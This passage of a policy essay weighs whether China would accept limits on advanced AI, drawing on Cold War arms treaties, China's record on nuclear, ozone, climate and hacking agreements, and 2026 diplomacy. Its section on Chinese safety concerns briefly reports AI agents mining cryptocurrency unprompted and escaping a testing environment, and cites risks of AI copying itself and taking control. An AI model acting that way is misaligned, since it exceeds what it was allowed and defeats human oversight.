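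SALT I expired in 1977, though both countries kept to its limits for several more years. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, eleven years after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then Russia was far weaker, and American leaders no longer thought they needed the treaty. This gives Chinese leaders reason to worry if they are asked to trust the winner of an AI race.

### A promise that nobody could check

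Fewer pressures led to the Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972. Neither side was clearly ahead, and nothing like the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both. Governments could sign because they thought they were giving up very little. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. American officials considered them unreliable, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for them.

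The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government was expanding its weapons programme behind a network of apparently civilian laboratories. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to it in 1992. R Street notes that investigators later found secret programmes in Iraq and South Africa as well.

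The Soviet Union gained biological weapons by cheating after the United States had given up its own. It couldn't use them to dictate terms, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and it collapsed with its biological arsenal intact. Cheating for 17 years before the defection brought it no decisive advantage. An AI treaty would lack this protection if a few months of cheating were enough to win.

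### Did American pressure produce the INF Treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, or INF Treaty, is the strongest example of a rival making concessions to a more powerful United States. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles that could hit any city in Western Europe. In response, NATO prepared to station new American missiles there and offered to negotiate. In 1981, President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. The Soviet Union rejected it, and walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived in late 1983.

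Four years later, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the zero option and more. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

Gorbachev made several other concessions that year. In February, he stopped insisting that the treaty be linked to limits on long-range weapons and on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In April, he agreed to scrap 239 new Oka missiles, even though the Soviet military had tested them only to 400 kilometres and the treaty covered only missiles with ranges of at least 500. According to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, his government also proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which went further than the Americans would accept.

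Several historians credit American pressure. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, calls the treaty a "natural culmination" of Reagan's military build-up, because Reagan had always meant to become strong enough to negotiate large reductions. But he doesn't think the build-up was sufficient. The Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran, had weakened Reagan at home, and a treaty gave him a chance to end his presidency with a success. William Inboden goes further, arguing that Reagan combined pressure with conciliation to bring about a "negotiated surrender". Reviewers in a 2023 roundtable published by SHAFR, the American society of diplomatic historians, disagreed about whether he was right.

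Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) gives the explanation closest to a loss of hope of dominance. It argues that the Soviet economy was under much greater strain in the 1980s than earlier scholars had assumed, and that this decline explains a large part of the change in Soviet foreign policy. Brooks and Wohlforth looked especially at conservative officials, who disliked Gorbachev's ideas but had to deal with the same economic problems. In a separate essay, Wohlforth writes that one would expect a declining power in that position to appease its stronger rival. The political scientist Robert English replied that this account neglects the influence of Gorbachev and the reformers around him.

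Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, also gives Gorbachev the larger role. He thinks Reagan's weapons mattered less than his wish to abolish nuclear arms and his ability to reassure Gorbachev that he meant it. Gorbachev said in 1999 that his government was not afraid of SDI, since its experts thought the shield would not work. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev thought the American build-up had perhaps played "no role whatsoever". People who made large concessions have a reason to deny being forced into them, and Leffler acknowledges that many other Soviet officials said the opposite.

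Savranskaya and Blanton give a more complicated account. Soviet military planners had realised by the 1970s that they couldn't win a nuclear war in Europe. Their plans required troops to advance 150 kilometres a day, but studies found that even 50 would be impossible on a radioactive battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die. Fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, when Gorbachev made his most important concessions. But he still feared the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and called them "a gun pressed to our temple".

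The timing suggests that pressure shaped the terms more than it brought about the agreement. When the United States put its missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. The missiles were still there when the two sides reached an agreement in 1987, but the Soviet Union had a new leader. But Reagan would have had very little to trade for the SS-20s if NATO had not deployed missiles of its own. And if Brooks and Wohlforth are right, economic decline made a leader like Gorbachev more likely and left his opponents few good alternatives.

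Even so, another Soviet leader might have refused. Gorbachev kept his top general out of the meeting where he gave up the Oka, and his defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced Sokolov that May, after a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. Events like these are hard to use as a basis for predicting what China would do.

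Gorbachev's position also differed from the one Aschenbrenner imagines for Xi. His economy was failing, but he had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than the United States, and could safely give up a few thousand missiles. Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev had recognised that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely, a belief that made unequal cuts acceptable. A Chinese leader who expected the United States to gain power over him through superintelligence would have good reason to believe the opposite.

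Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors visited missile bases and factories in both countries until 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned.

### Lost hope, parity and fear compared

The entries below concern the principal rivals, so for the NPT they describe the United States and the Soviet Union, not the countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons.

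| Case | Had the weaker side lost hope? | Were the rivals near parity? | Did they share a strong fear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No, but Britain feared falling behind | Yes for Britain and the US, and Japan was strong in its own region | Mostly of the cost | Lasted until the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | Not enough to agree | No agreement |
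| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | No | No | Yes, of nuclear war and fallout | Both survive |
| NPT, 1968 | No | Getting closer | Yes, of more nuclear powers | Still in force |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes, of a first strike and a costlier race | Five-year freeze, and limits on defences until 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Unclear | Not strongly | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated |
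| INF Treaty, 1987 | Partly, in its economy | Yes, in nuclear weapons | Yes, of nuclear war | Lasted until 2019 |

Shared fear appears in more of the successful cases than either of the other conditions, but seven cases are too few to estimate how likely it is to produce a deal. Six of them involve the same two governments, and each agreement made the next one easier to negotiate. Several entries are also judgement calls, and knowing that leaders signed an agreement makes it easier to conclude that they were afraid.

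The list leaves out most of the occasions when fear led to nothing or made matters worse. The first Soviet atomic test frightened Americans in 1949, and within months Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing and set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. Parity didn't reliably lead to agreements either. It lasted for about two decades, and the superpowers spent many of those years without agreeing on anything important.

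The Cold War hardly tested Aschenbrenner's condition. Once both superpowers could retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither had to accept that it had lost until the Soviet Union fell apart. The clearest examples of governments without hope of winning are ones that had just lost a war. Germany signed a treaty in 1919 that strictly limited its armed forces, but soon evaded the limits by secretly developing tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union during the 1920s.

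The Soviet Union signed the test ban while it was behind and hoped to catch up, and it agreed to limit its missiles after it had nearly caught up. Even these few cases refute the claim that rivals always wait until they have lost hope before they negotiate. Aschenbrenner could reply that no nuclear agreement of the period required either superpower to give up a weapon that would have won the Cold War outright. The Baruch Plan came closest to requiring this, but Stalin rejected it.

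## How China has negotiated over weapons, ozone, climate and hacking

In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. Mao Zedong was then in much the same position as Stalin in 1946. China had no bomb, the Soviet Union had withdrawn its promise of nuclear help four years earlier, and the United States had about 28,000 warheads. China still refused to sign, which suggests that being far behind does not always make a government willing to bargain.

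He refused. Within a week, his government replied by proposing that every country destroy its nuclear weapons, stop underground tests too, and close its military bases abroad, according to the *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Washington was certain to reject this.

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), released that day, called the test ban "a big fraud" that protected the monopoly of the three countries that signed it first. It argued that nuclear powers were "haughty" towards countries without the bomb, and that a complete ban would become more likely once the nuclear powers' opponents had the bomb too. This argument is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's theory, because it makes catching up a condition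 for a deal.

Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that Mao had not lost hope, because his scientists were only 15 months from success. The case supports his claim that a rival won't bargain while it can still catch up. But it also shows how hard it is to take that hope away, even with a lead of 28,000 warheads to none.

### Signing once it had the bomb

China also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) describes China's objection to a nuclear monopoly held by the two superpowers. China joined in March 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons, and joining put no ceiling on its arsenal. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros) connects the timing to China's efforts to repair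 its image after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France was also about to join, which would have left China as the only one of the five outside the treaty.

The 1996 comprehensive nuclear test ban required much more of China. Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons capabilities. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in knowledge about warheads. China's military scientists had deep reservations.

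But China had come under pressure to sign. The other four nuclear powers had stopped testing by the end of January 1996, leaving China as the only one still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested against tests near their borders. Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995, and after China signed, the two governments began negotiating about $5.3 billion in Japanese loans.

China had also nearly finished the nuclear tests it wanted to do. It carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and promised to stop testing from the next day. The government declared that it now had a "capable and effective" nuclear force in a statement that its UN ambassador circulated with *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin, 1996). It is hard to tell whether China signed because of the pressure or because it no longer needed the tests, since both applied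 that summer.

The terms also gave China some protection. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* reports that, until late in the talks, Chinese negotiators held out for safeguards against the abuse of inspections and for a rule that the treaty could take effect only after every country capable of testing had joined. That rule gave each of those countries a veto, and the treaty has never entered into force. China and the United States have both signed it but not ratified it.

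American officials now accuse China of cheating by setting off a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT in June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The Hiroshima bomb was about 1,500 times as powerful. Nobody has publicly confirmed the charge, and an explosion that small is very difficult to verify from abroad.

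China has accepted international weapons inspections. By the end of 2024, it had received 701 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), by China's State Council Information Office. The convention requires every member to give up chemical weapons, so accepting inspections didn't commit China to a weaker chemical arsenal than its rivals. Most of the inspections were also at civilian factories, where inspectors would learn little about how to attack China's missiles.

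### Why China avoids nuclear arms talks

No treaty limits the number of China's nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, China said it would consider arms talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988, it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions instead of a halving, according to Gill and Medeiros.

The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 warheads between them in the early 1980s. In January 2026, the United States had 5,042 and Russia had 5,420, according to a Swedish institute's estimates reported in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. The combined total has fallen by about four fifths, well past China's original condition, yet China has still not joined any talks on reductions. China had only about 620 warheads, so its complaint about unequal arsenals is reasonable. But its condition has also become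 a convenient way to refuse talks, because nobody can say when the others will have cut enough.

China's 2025 white paper is vague about when China would join nuclear arms talks. It says that the countries with the largest arsenals must make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that all five recognised nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government also claims to keep its own forces at the minimum that security requires, but gives no number. Liang (2026), of the Arms Control Association, reports a Pentagon estimate that China could have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. The Pentagon sees "no appetite" in Beijing for arms control.

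Wu (2025) offers a more general explanation in *Keeping Pace with the Times*. He argues that China, as the weaker side, developed its own tradition of arms control, in which it builds up its forces before reassuring anyone and stays highly secretive. Secrecy can protect a country with few weapons, because an enemy can't destroy missiles it can't find. Wu thinks this approach is running into trouble as China's forces grow. A larger arsenal frightens other countries more, and should make China less dependent on hiding it.

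Taiwan is another obstacle. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. It had warned in April 2001 that such sales could damage cooperation against the spread of weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). In the late 1990s, it stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register because the United States had listed exports to Taiwan there. Beijing could also suspend an AI dialogue after the next arms sale, even if it had no objection to the dialogue itself.

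### A small opening in 2026

As recently as October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said it would be neither fair nor reasonable to include China in disarmament talks. But American officials had told reporters in September that they were quietly discussing nuclear weapons with China. CNN then reported that China had proposed visits to each country's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that it had not.

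On 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no date for it. Putin admitted that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the organisation's director, Daryl Kimball, objected that the five nuclear powers had made a stronger statement in 2022 and that their existing dialogue had produced no tangible results since 2010.

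In his published remarks, Xi left out the usual demand that the larger arsenals shrink first. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more. If that is accurate, China has said what it would want in return for limiting its arsenal, which it has not done in public since the 1980s. The United States would still have about 3,000 warheads, almost five times as many as China. But Trump is the only source, and he may have turned a rhetorical question into an offer.

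*From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests that China, Russia and the United States could start by warning one another before missile tests. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily told the United States about two tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step would be to limit each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the figure in the expired New START treaty. China would probably stay below 700 even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. Beijing might accept the limit because it would apply equally to all three countries and leave China room to expand its arsenal.

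### The ozone treaty and its fund

Chinese leaders were more willing to accept limits on refrigerants than on warheads. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. China stayed out at first. Rich countries had released most of these gases, and the Chinese government didn't want its people to lose cheap refrigerators just as they were beginning to afford them.

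In 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. Developing countries also got ten more years than rich ones to phase out the chemicals. Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to trade in them. China joined in June 1991 and later became the fund's largest recipient.

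The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. Its members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. China stopped nearly all its CFC production in 2007, more than two years before its deadline.

Some Chinese factories later cheated. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, other researchers traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The fund had helped to get China into the treaty, but foreign scientists could catch the cheating only because the gas drifted across borders. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in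 the air, and if inspectors took five years to discover one, they would be far too late to stop the breakout that Aschenbrenner fears.

### What climate treaties can tell us about AI

Climate treaties have a disappointing record, as Aschenbrenner says, and he thinks climate change is a much easier problem than AI. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries but none for China. The United States never ratified it, partly because senators objected to that exemption.

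The deadlock eased in November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi announced their countries' targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. By around 2030, China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from growing and get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources. The announcement bound neither country, but it made a worldwide deal easier to reach because the two largest emitters were no longer waiting for each other. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement a year later.

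Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target, and no court or council can punish it for missing one. China could therefore agree without letting the United States decide how fast China's economy should grow. China's emissions rose by roughly another fifth over the next decade before levelling off. Trump has taken the United States out of the agreement twice, and China has stayed in. In 2025, the UN estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with the 3 to 3.5°C that forecasters expected when governments adopted the agreement. Cheap solar panels probably account for much of that progress, and 2.8°C is still far above the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

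Climate treaties struggle mainly because each country pays the full cost of its own cuts while the benefits go to everyone. Suppose a cut costs a country $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of damage worldwide, 15 per cent of it in that country. The world gains $2 billion, but the country loses $550 million. Ozone was easier because the benefits were so much larger than the costs. In the late 1980s, American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone.

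If superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty would be easier than a climate treaty in two ways. The United States and China would each have a strong reason of their own to avoid building superintelligence, and they would need far fewer partners. But cheating on an AI treaty might give a country a decisive advantage. A country that cheats on its climate target gets slightly cheaper energy, which doesn't let it dictate terms to the world, and other governments have decades to react. Neither the successes nor the failures of environmental treaties are therefore strong evidence about whether an AI treaty would work.

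### The promise not to steal trade secrets

The situation behind the 2015 hacking agreement was closer to an arms race, because Chinese agencies were hacking to gain an advantage over the United States. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. In the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi's first state visit to Washington, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate, and the two presidents announced a deal on 25 September.

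China and the United States each promised not to hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for their own companies. They could still spy on each other for national security. The promise had the same wording for both countries but required China to give up more, since the United States insisted that it didn't steal secrets for American companies anyway.

The evidence on whether China complied with the hacking agreement is mixed. In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline began about a year before the agreement, while Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under tighter control. The remaining hackers had also become more skilled, so investigators may have missed more of their intrusions. In late 2018, a senior NSA official said that China was clearly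 violating the agreement. The Justice Department then charged two men with stealing secrets from dozens of companies on behalf of the Ministry of State Security.

The threat of sanctions probably helped win a promise and a year or two of partial restraint. By 2018, the United States and China were in a trade war, and Beijing had less reason to protect the relationship. An AI agreement that relied on the same kind of threat might fail in the same way, because a country already under sanctions has less to lose by breaking its word.

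### Four explanations for when China signs

China's choices fit several explanations. It may sign once it has the capability it wanted, when others pay it to, when refusing starts to harm its interests, or when the terms don't leave it permanently behind.

| Agreement | China's response | Did it already have the capability it wanted? | Did others pay? | Was refusing costly? | Would the terms leave it behind? |
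|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Refused | No | No | Not enough to matter | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Joined in 1991 | No, its industry was still growing | Yes | Yes, through lost trade | No, it got ten extra years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined in 1992 | Yes | No | Yes, through isolation | No, it kept its weapons |
| Comprehensive test ban | Signed in 1996 but didn't ratify | Yes | Partly, through renewed Japanese aid | Yes | Partly, in test data |
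| Climate announcement | Agreed in 2014 | Doesn't apply | No | Somewhat | No, it chose its own target |
| Hacking promise | Agreed in 2015 | Doesn't apply | No | Yes, through sanctions | Not in its wording |
| Three-way nuclear cuts | Has refused so far | Not yet, to judge by its build-up | No | Not very | Probably |

The last explanation fits best, since China refused both times it expected the terms to leave it well behind. But it's unclear how far behind counts. China accepted the 1996 test ban despite having far less test data than the United States, presumably because it thought its warheads were good enough. What China stood to lose by refusing explains its decisions almost as well, and seven cases are too few to tell which matters more.

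Chinese leaders may also have come to see the spread of weapons as more dangerous. *The Evolution of China's Nonproliferation Policy since the 1990s* attributes the shift in China's policy partly to this growing recognition, along with concern about China's image, its wish for stable relations with Washington, and American policy. Recognition of the danger is the most hopeful explanation for AI, because it doesn't require the United States to reward or threaten China.

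### What this record suggests about AI

Aschenbrenner's offer has features that China has refused before. It would come when China was far behind, and it would keep China there. It includes a share in the benefits of AI, but China would have to give up the AI race first and trust the winner to share them later. The ozone fund, by contrast, paid Chinese factories while they were switching to new chemicals. Its donors also had no reason to worry that better refrigerators would help China overpower them, but advanced chips might.

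A limit on AI development therefore looks more like nuclear arms control than like ozone or climate agreements. But the nuclear comparison is too pessimistic in one way. China has about an eighth as many warheads as the United States, while ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI companies are only about six to seven months behind American ones, so a freeze today would leave China much closer to equality in AI than in warheads. A shared ceiling, as in Plan A, would suit China even better, because it could catch up before the limit restrained it. China might accept a limit of 700 missiles and bombers for the same reason.

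In another way, the comparison is too optimistic. China could stop testing nuclear weapons because it had enough of them, and even a small arsenal can deter an attack if some of it survives. There may be no similar point at which a country has enough AI. If the second-best system gives no protection against the best one, a government that waits until it feels secure might never sign. China also took more than 27 years after its first nuclear test to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an AI race is unlikely to last that long.

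China also faces little of the pressure that worked in 1996, when it stopped nuclear testing after all the other nuclear powers had stopped and it was the only one left to blame. In AI, the United States leads and is still racing, so China can point to the United States whenever anyone asks it to slow down. If American companies slowed down first, as Amodei and Kokotajlo have proposed, China would lose that excuse, but it could also use the time to catch up. The American government would have to decide whether the extra pressure on China was worth that risk.

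Beijing would probably find it easier to accept an agreement that kept dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the privileges of a recognized nuclear-weapon state, and in this case it would also help write the rules for everyone else.

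## What Beijing and Washington say and do about limits on AI

Aschenbrenner assumes that China hopes for AI dominance and that this hope blocks a treaty. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Most of what Chinese leaders have published about AI concerns industry, exports and influence abroad, and in the autumn of 2026 the American president made the bluntest refusals to limit AI.

### Three aims that "dominance" can cover

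In Aschenbrenner's argument, dominance means roughly a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival. China's government could want that, or it could want to lead the world in AI research and industry, much as China already does in solar panels. It might also care mostly about spreading AI through China's economy and selling it abroad, and not much about who has the best model.

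China has officially aimed to lead the world in AI since July 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, published a development plan for the technology. Under the plan, by 2030 China's AI should reach a world-leading level, the country should be the world's main centre of AI innovation, and its core AI industry should be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates). China could meet these targets even if its rivals were nearly as good. The plan also came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want from AI now.

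Newer Chinese policies are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The policy targets more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Two months later, the Communist Party's proposals for the current five-year plan called for fully implementing "AI+" and taking a leading position in industrial applications.

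Beijing is also trying to spread AI abroad. Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in 2025 and said it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. These offers would win China friends and customers but would not limit what Chinese companies can build.

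Most of the evidence that China wants to be the first to build superintelligence comes from its companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes Chinese laboratories as no less focused on superintelligence than American ones. Executives have commercial reasons to talk this way, since it attracts investors and engineers. Their companies' ambitions aren't necessarily the Chinese government's, though the government hasn't told them to aim lower.

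The same article puts China's compute at about a seventh of America's. This is weak evidence of China's ambition, because American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips. China might have ended up with a seventh whether its government badly wanted to win or was content to be second.

| Possible aim | Best evidence that China has it | Limits that would threaten it |
|---|---|---|
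| Lead the world in AI | The 2017 plan | A freeze that kept Chinese models behind American ones |
| Build superintelligence first | Statements by Alibaba and other companies | Any ban or low ceiling that inspectors could enforce |
| Spread AI at home and abroad | "AI+" and the new organisation in Shanghai | Rules against freely downloadable models, or a ceiling low enough to restrict ordinary uses |

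If Xi mostly wants to spread the use of AI, he has little hope of dominance to give up and would lose little from a ban on superintelligence. Washington would then not need to wait for him to lose hope before negotiating. However, a government that doesn't expect superintelligence also has little reason to fear it, and it might distrust the Americans' motives for wanting to inspect its data centres.

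### How seriously China takes the danger

In July, Xi called on the world to keep people in charge of AI at all times, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The first edition of Chinese regulators' AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, listed the risk that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The third edition, released on 14 September 2026, revised the classification of risks.

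The framework is guidance, so companies can legally ignore it. China also has binding rules, but they have mostly served a different purpose. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator to offer the public a chatbot, largely to ensure that it won't produce politically forbidden content. Beijing could legally use the same process to delay the release of dangerous models.

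There are signs that China's concerns are widening. Concordia AI, a Beijing research group that follows AI safety in China, finds that attention has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Several accidents probably contributed to this shift. Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. In March 2026, government warnings about data leaks from a popular AI agent led to a ban on its use by state workers. In September, after OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control", Hindustan Times reported.

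Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told Chinese state media that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. His position is very close to the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei wants the two governments to negotiate. Xue is an adviser, so his view doesn't commit the government, but state media probably would not have published it if his superiors found it unacceptable.

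Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to The Korea Times's summary of Concordia's 2026 report. This shows that researchers are interested in the subject and have funding to study it, but publishing papers doesn't oblige companies to test their models.

The figures for companies are less encouraging. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety results alongside any release in the past year, and a developer needed to do so only once to be counted. Some of the other five may have run tests and kept the results private, but a foreign government couldn't tell whether they had.

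### Whether China has rejected a slowdown

In September, the Associated Press quoted David Sacks as saying that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. If he is right, China would not negotiate a limit.

A few days earlier, responding to Amodei's essay, Sacks had been more cautious, predicting that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. The Chinese foreign ministry commented for the first time on 14 September, between Sacks's two statements. He was probably thinking of that comment when he made the second, although he didn't say so.

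Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). He said nothing about the pace of development. Sacks took the remark as a sign that Xi had rejected a slowdown, and so did Forlini (*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

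But Guo may have been responding to Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, rather than to his call for a slowdown. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the reporter asked about both. Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), which relays state television, mentions only American companies' claims that Chinese AI is a threat. It also quotes Guo in Chinese, objecting to people spreading "threat narratives", which sounds more like a reply to the warning.

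Bloomberg asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to clarify. On 15 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent it from getting out of control (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, 2026). He neither accepted nor refused a slowdown, though he had an easy opportunity to refuse.

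Sacks's claim goes further than the public record. He may have known something from private talks, and his prediction that China won't stop could still turn out to be right. But there is a little evidence against his claim. Babel's *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ*, relaying Reuters, reports that after the Washington summit Trump insisted Xi had agreed to leave everything as it was, whereas Xi had probably argued for more active regulation. This account is second-hand and hedged, but it fits Guo's reply better than a flat rejection would.

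### The suspicion that safety means containment

Chinese officials have reason to distrust Amodei's proposal that both countries slow down, because in the same essay he asked Washington to tighten the restrictions that slow China. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China doesn't need American permission to speed up or slow down. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the essay self-serving and thought Amodei was trying to keep a lead that was disappearing anyway.

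The essay also came at a bad time, four days after the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories on 8 September of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called this a normal industry practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst, said in the Associated Press article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology.

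China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in an article published on 13 September that some countries use their advantage in AI and appeals to national security to keep advanced technology from others, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. The article appeared a day after Amodei's essay, so Chen presumably wrote it before the essay came out. He was probably describing his general view of the United States, which would make this suspicion harder to remove than a quarrel over one essay.

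Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, has said that before serious talks can happen, the United States must show that safety rules apply just as effectively to its own AI companies. Hindustan Times adds that Beijing wants an equal say in what counts as a threat and wants Washington to make its goals clear before it commits to formal talks. These demands are reasonable, but Trump is currently unwilling to meet the first, so it is hard to tell whether Beijing means them. China has set reasonable-sounding conditions for nuclear arms talks since the 1980s and still hasn't joined any.

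Beijing also prefers a different forum. Guo wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). China can expect many friendly votes at the UN. Kratsios had ruled out anything that drifts towards global governance. The bilateral dialogue suits Washington better, but China joined it anyway, so the disagreement over forums doesn't seem decisive.

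### Why official statements prove little

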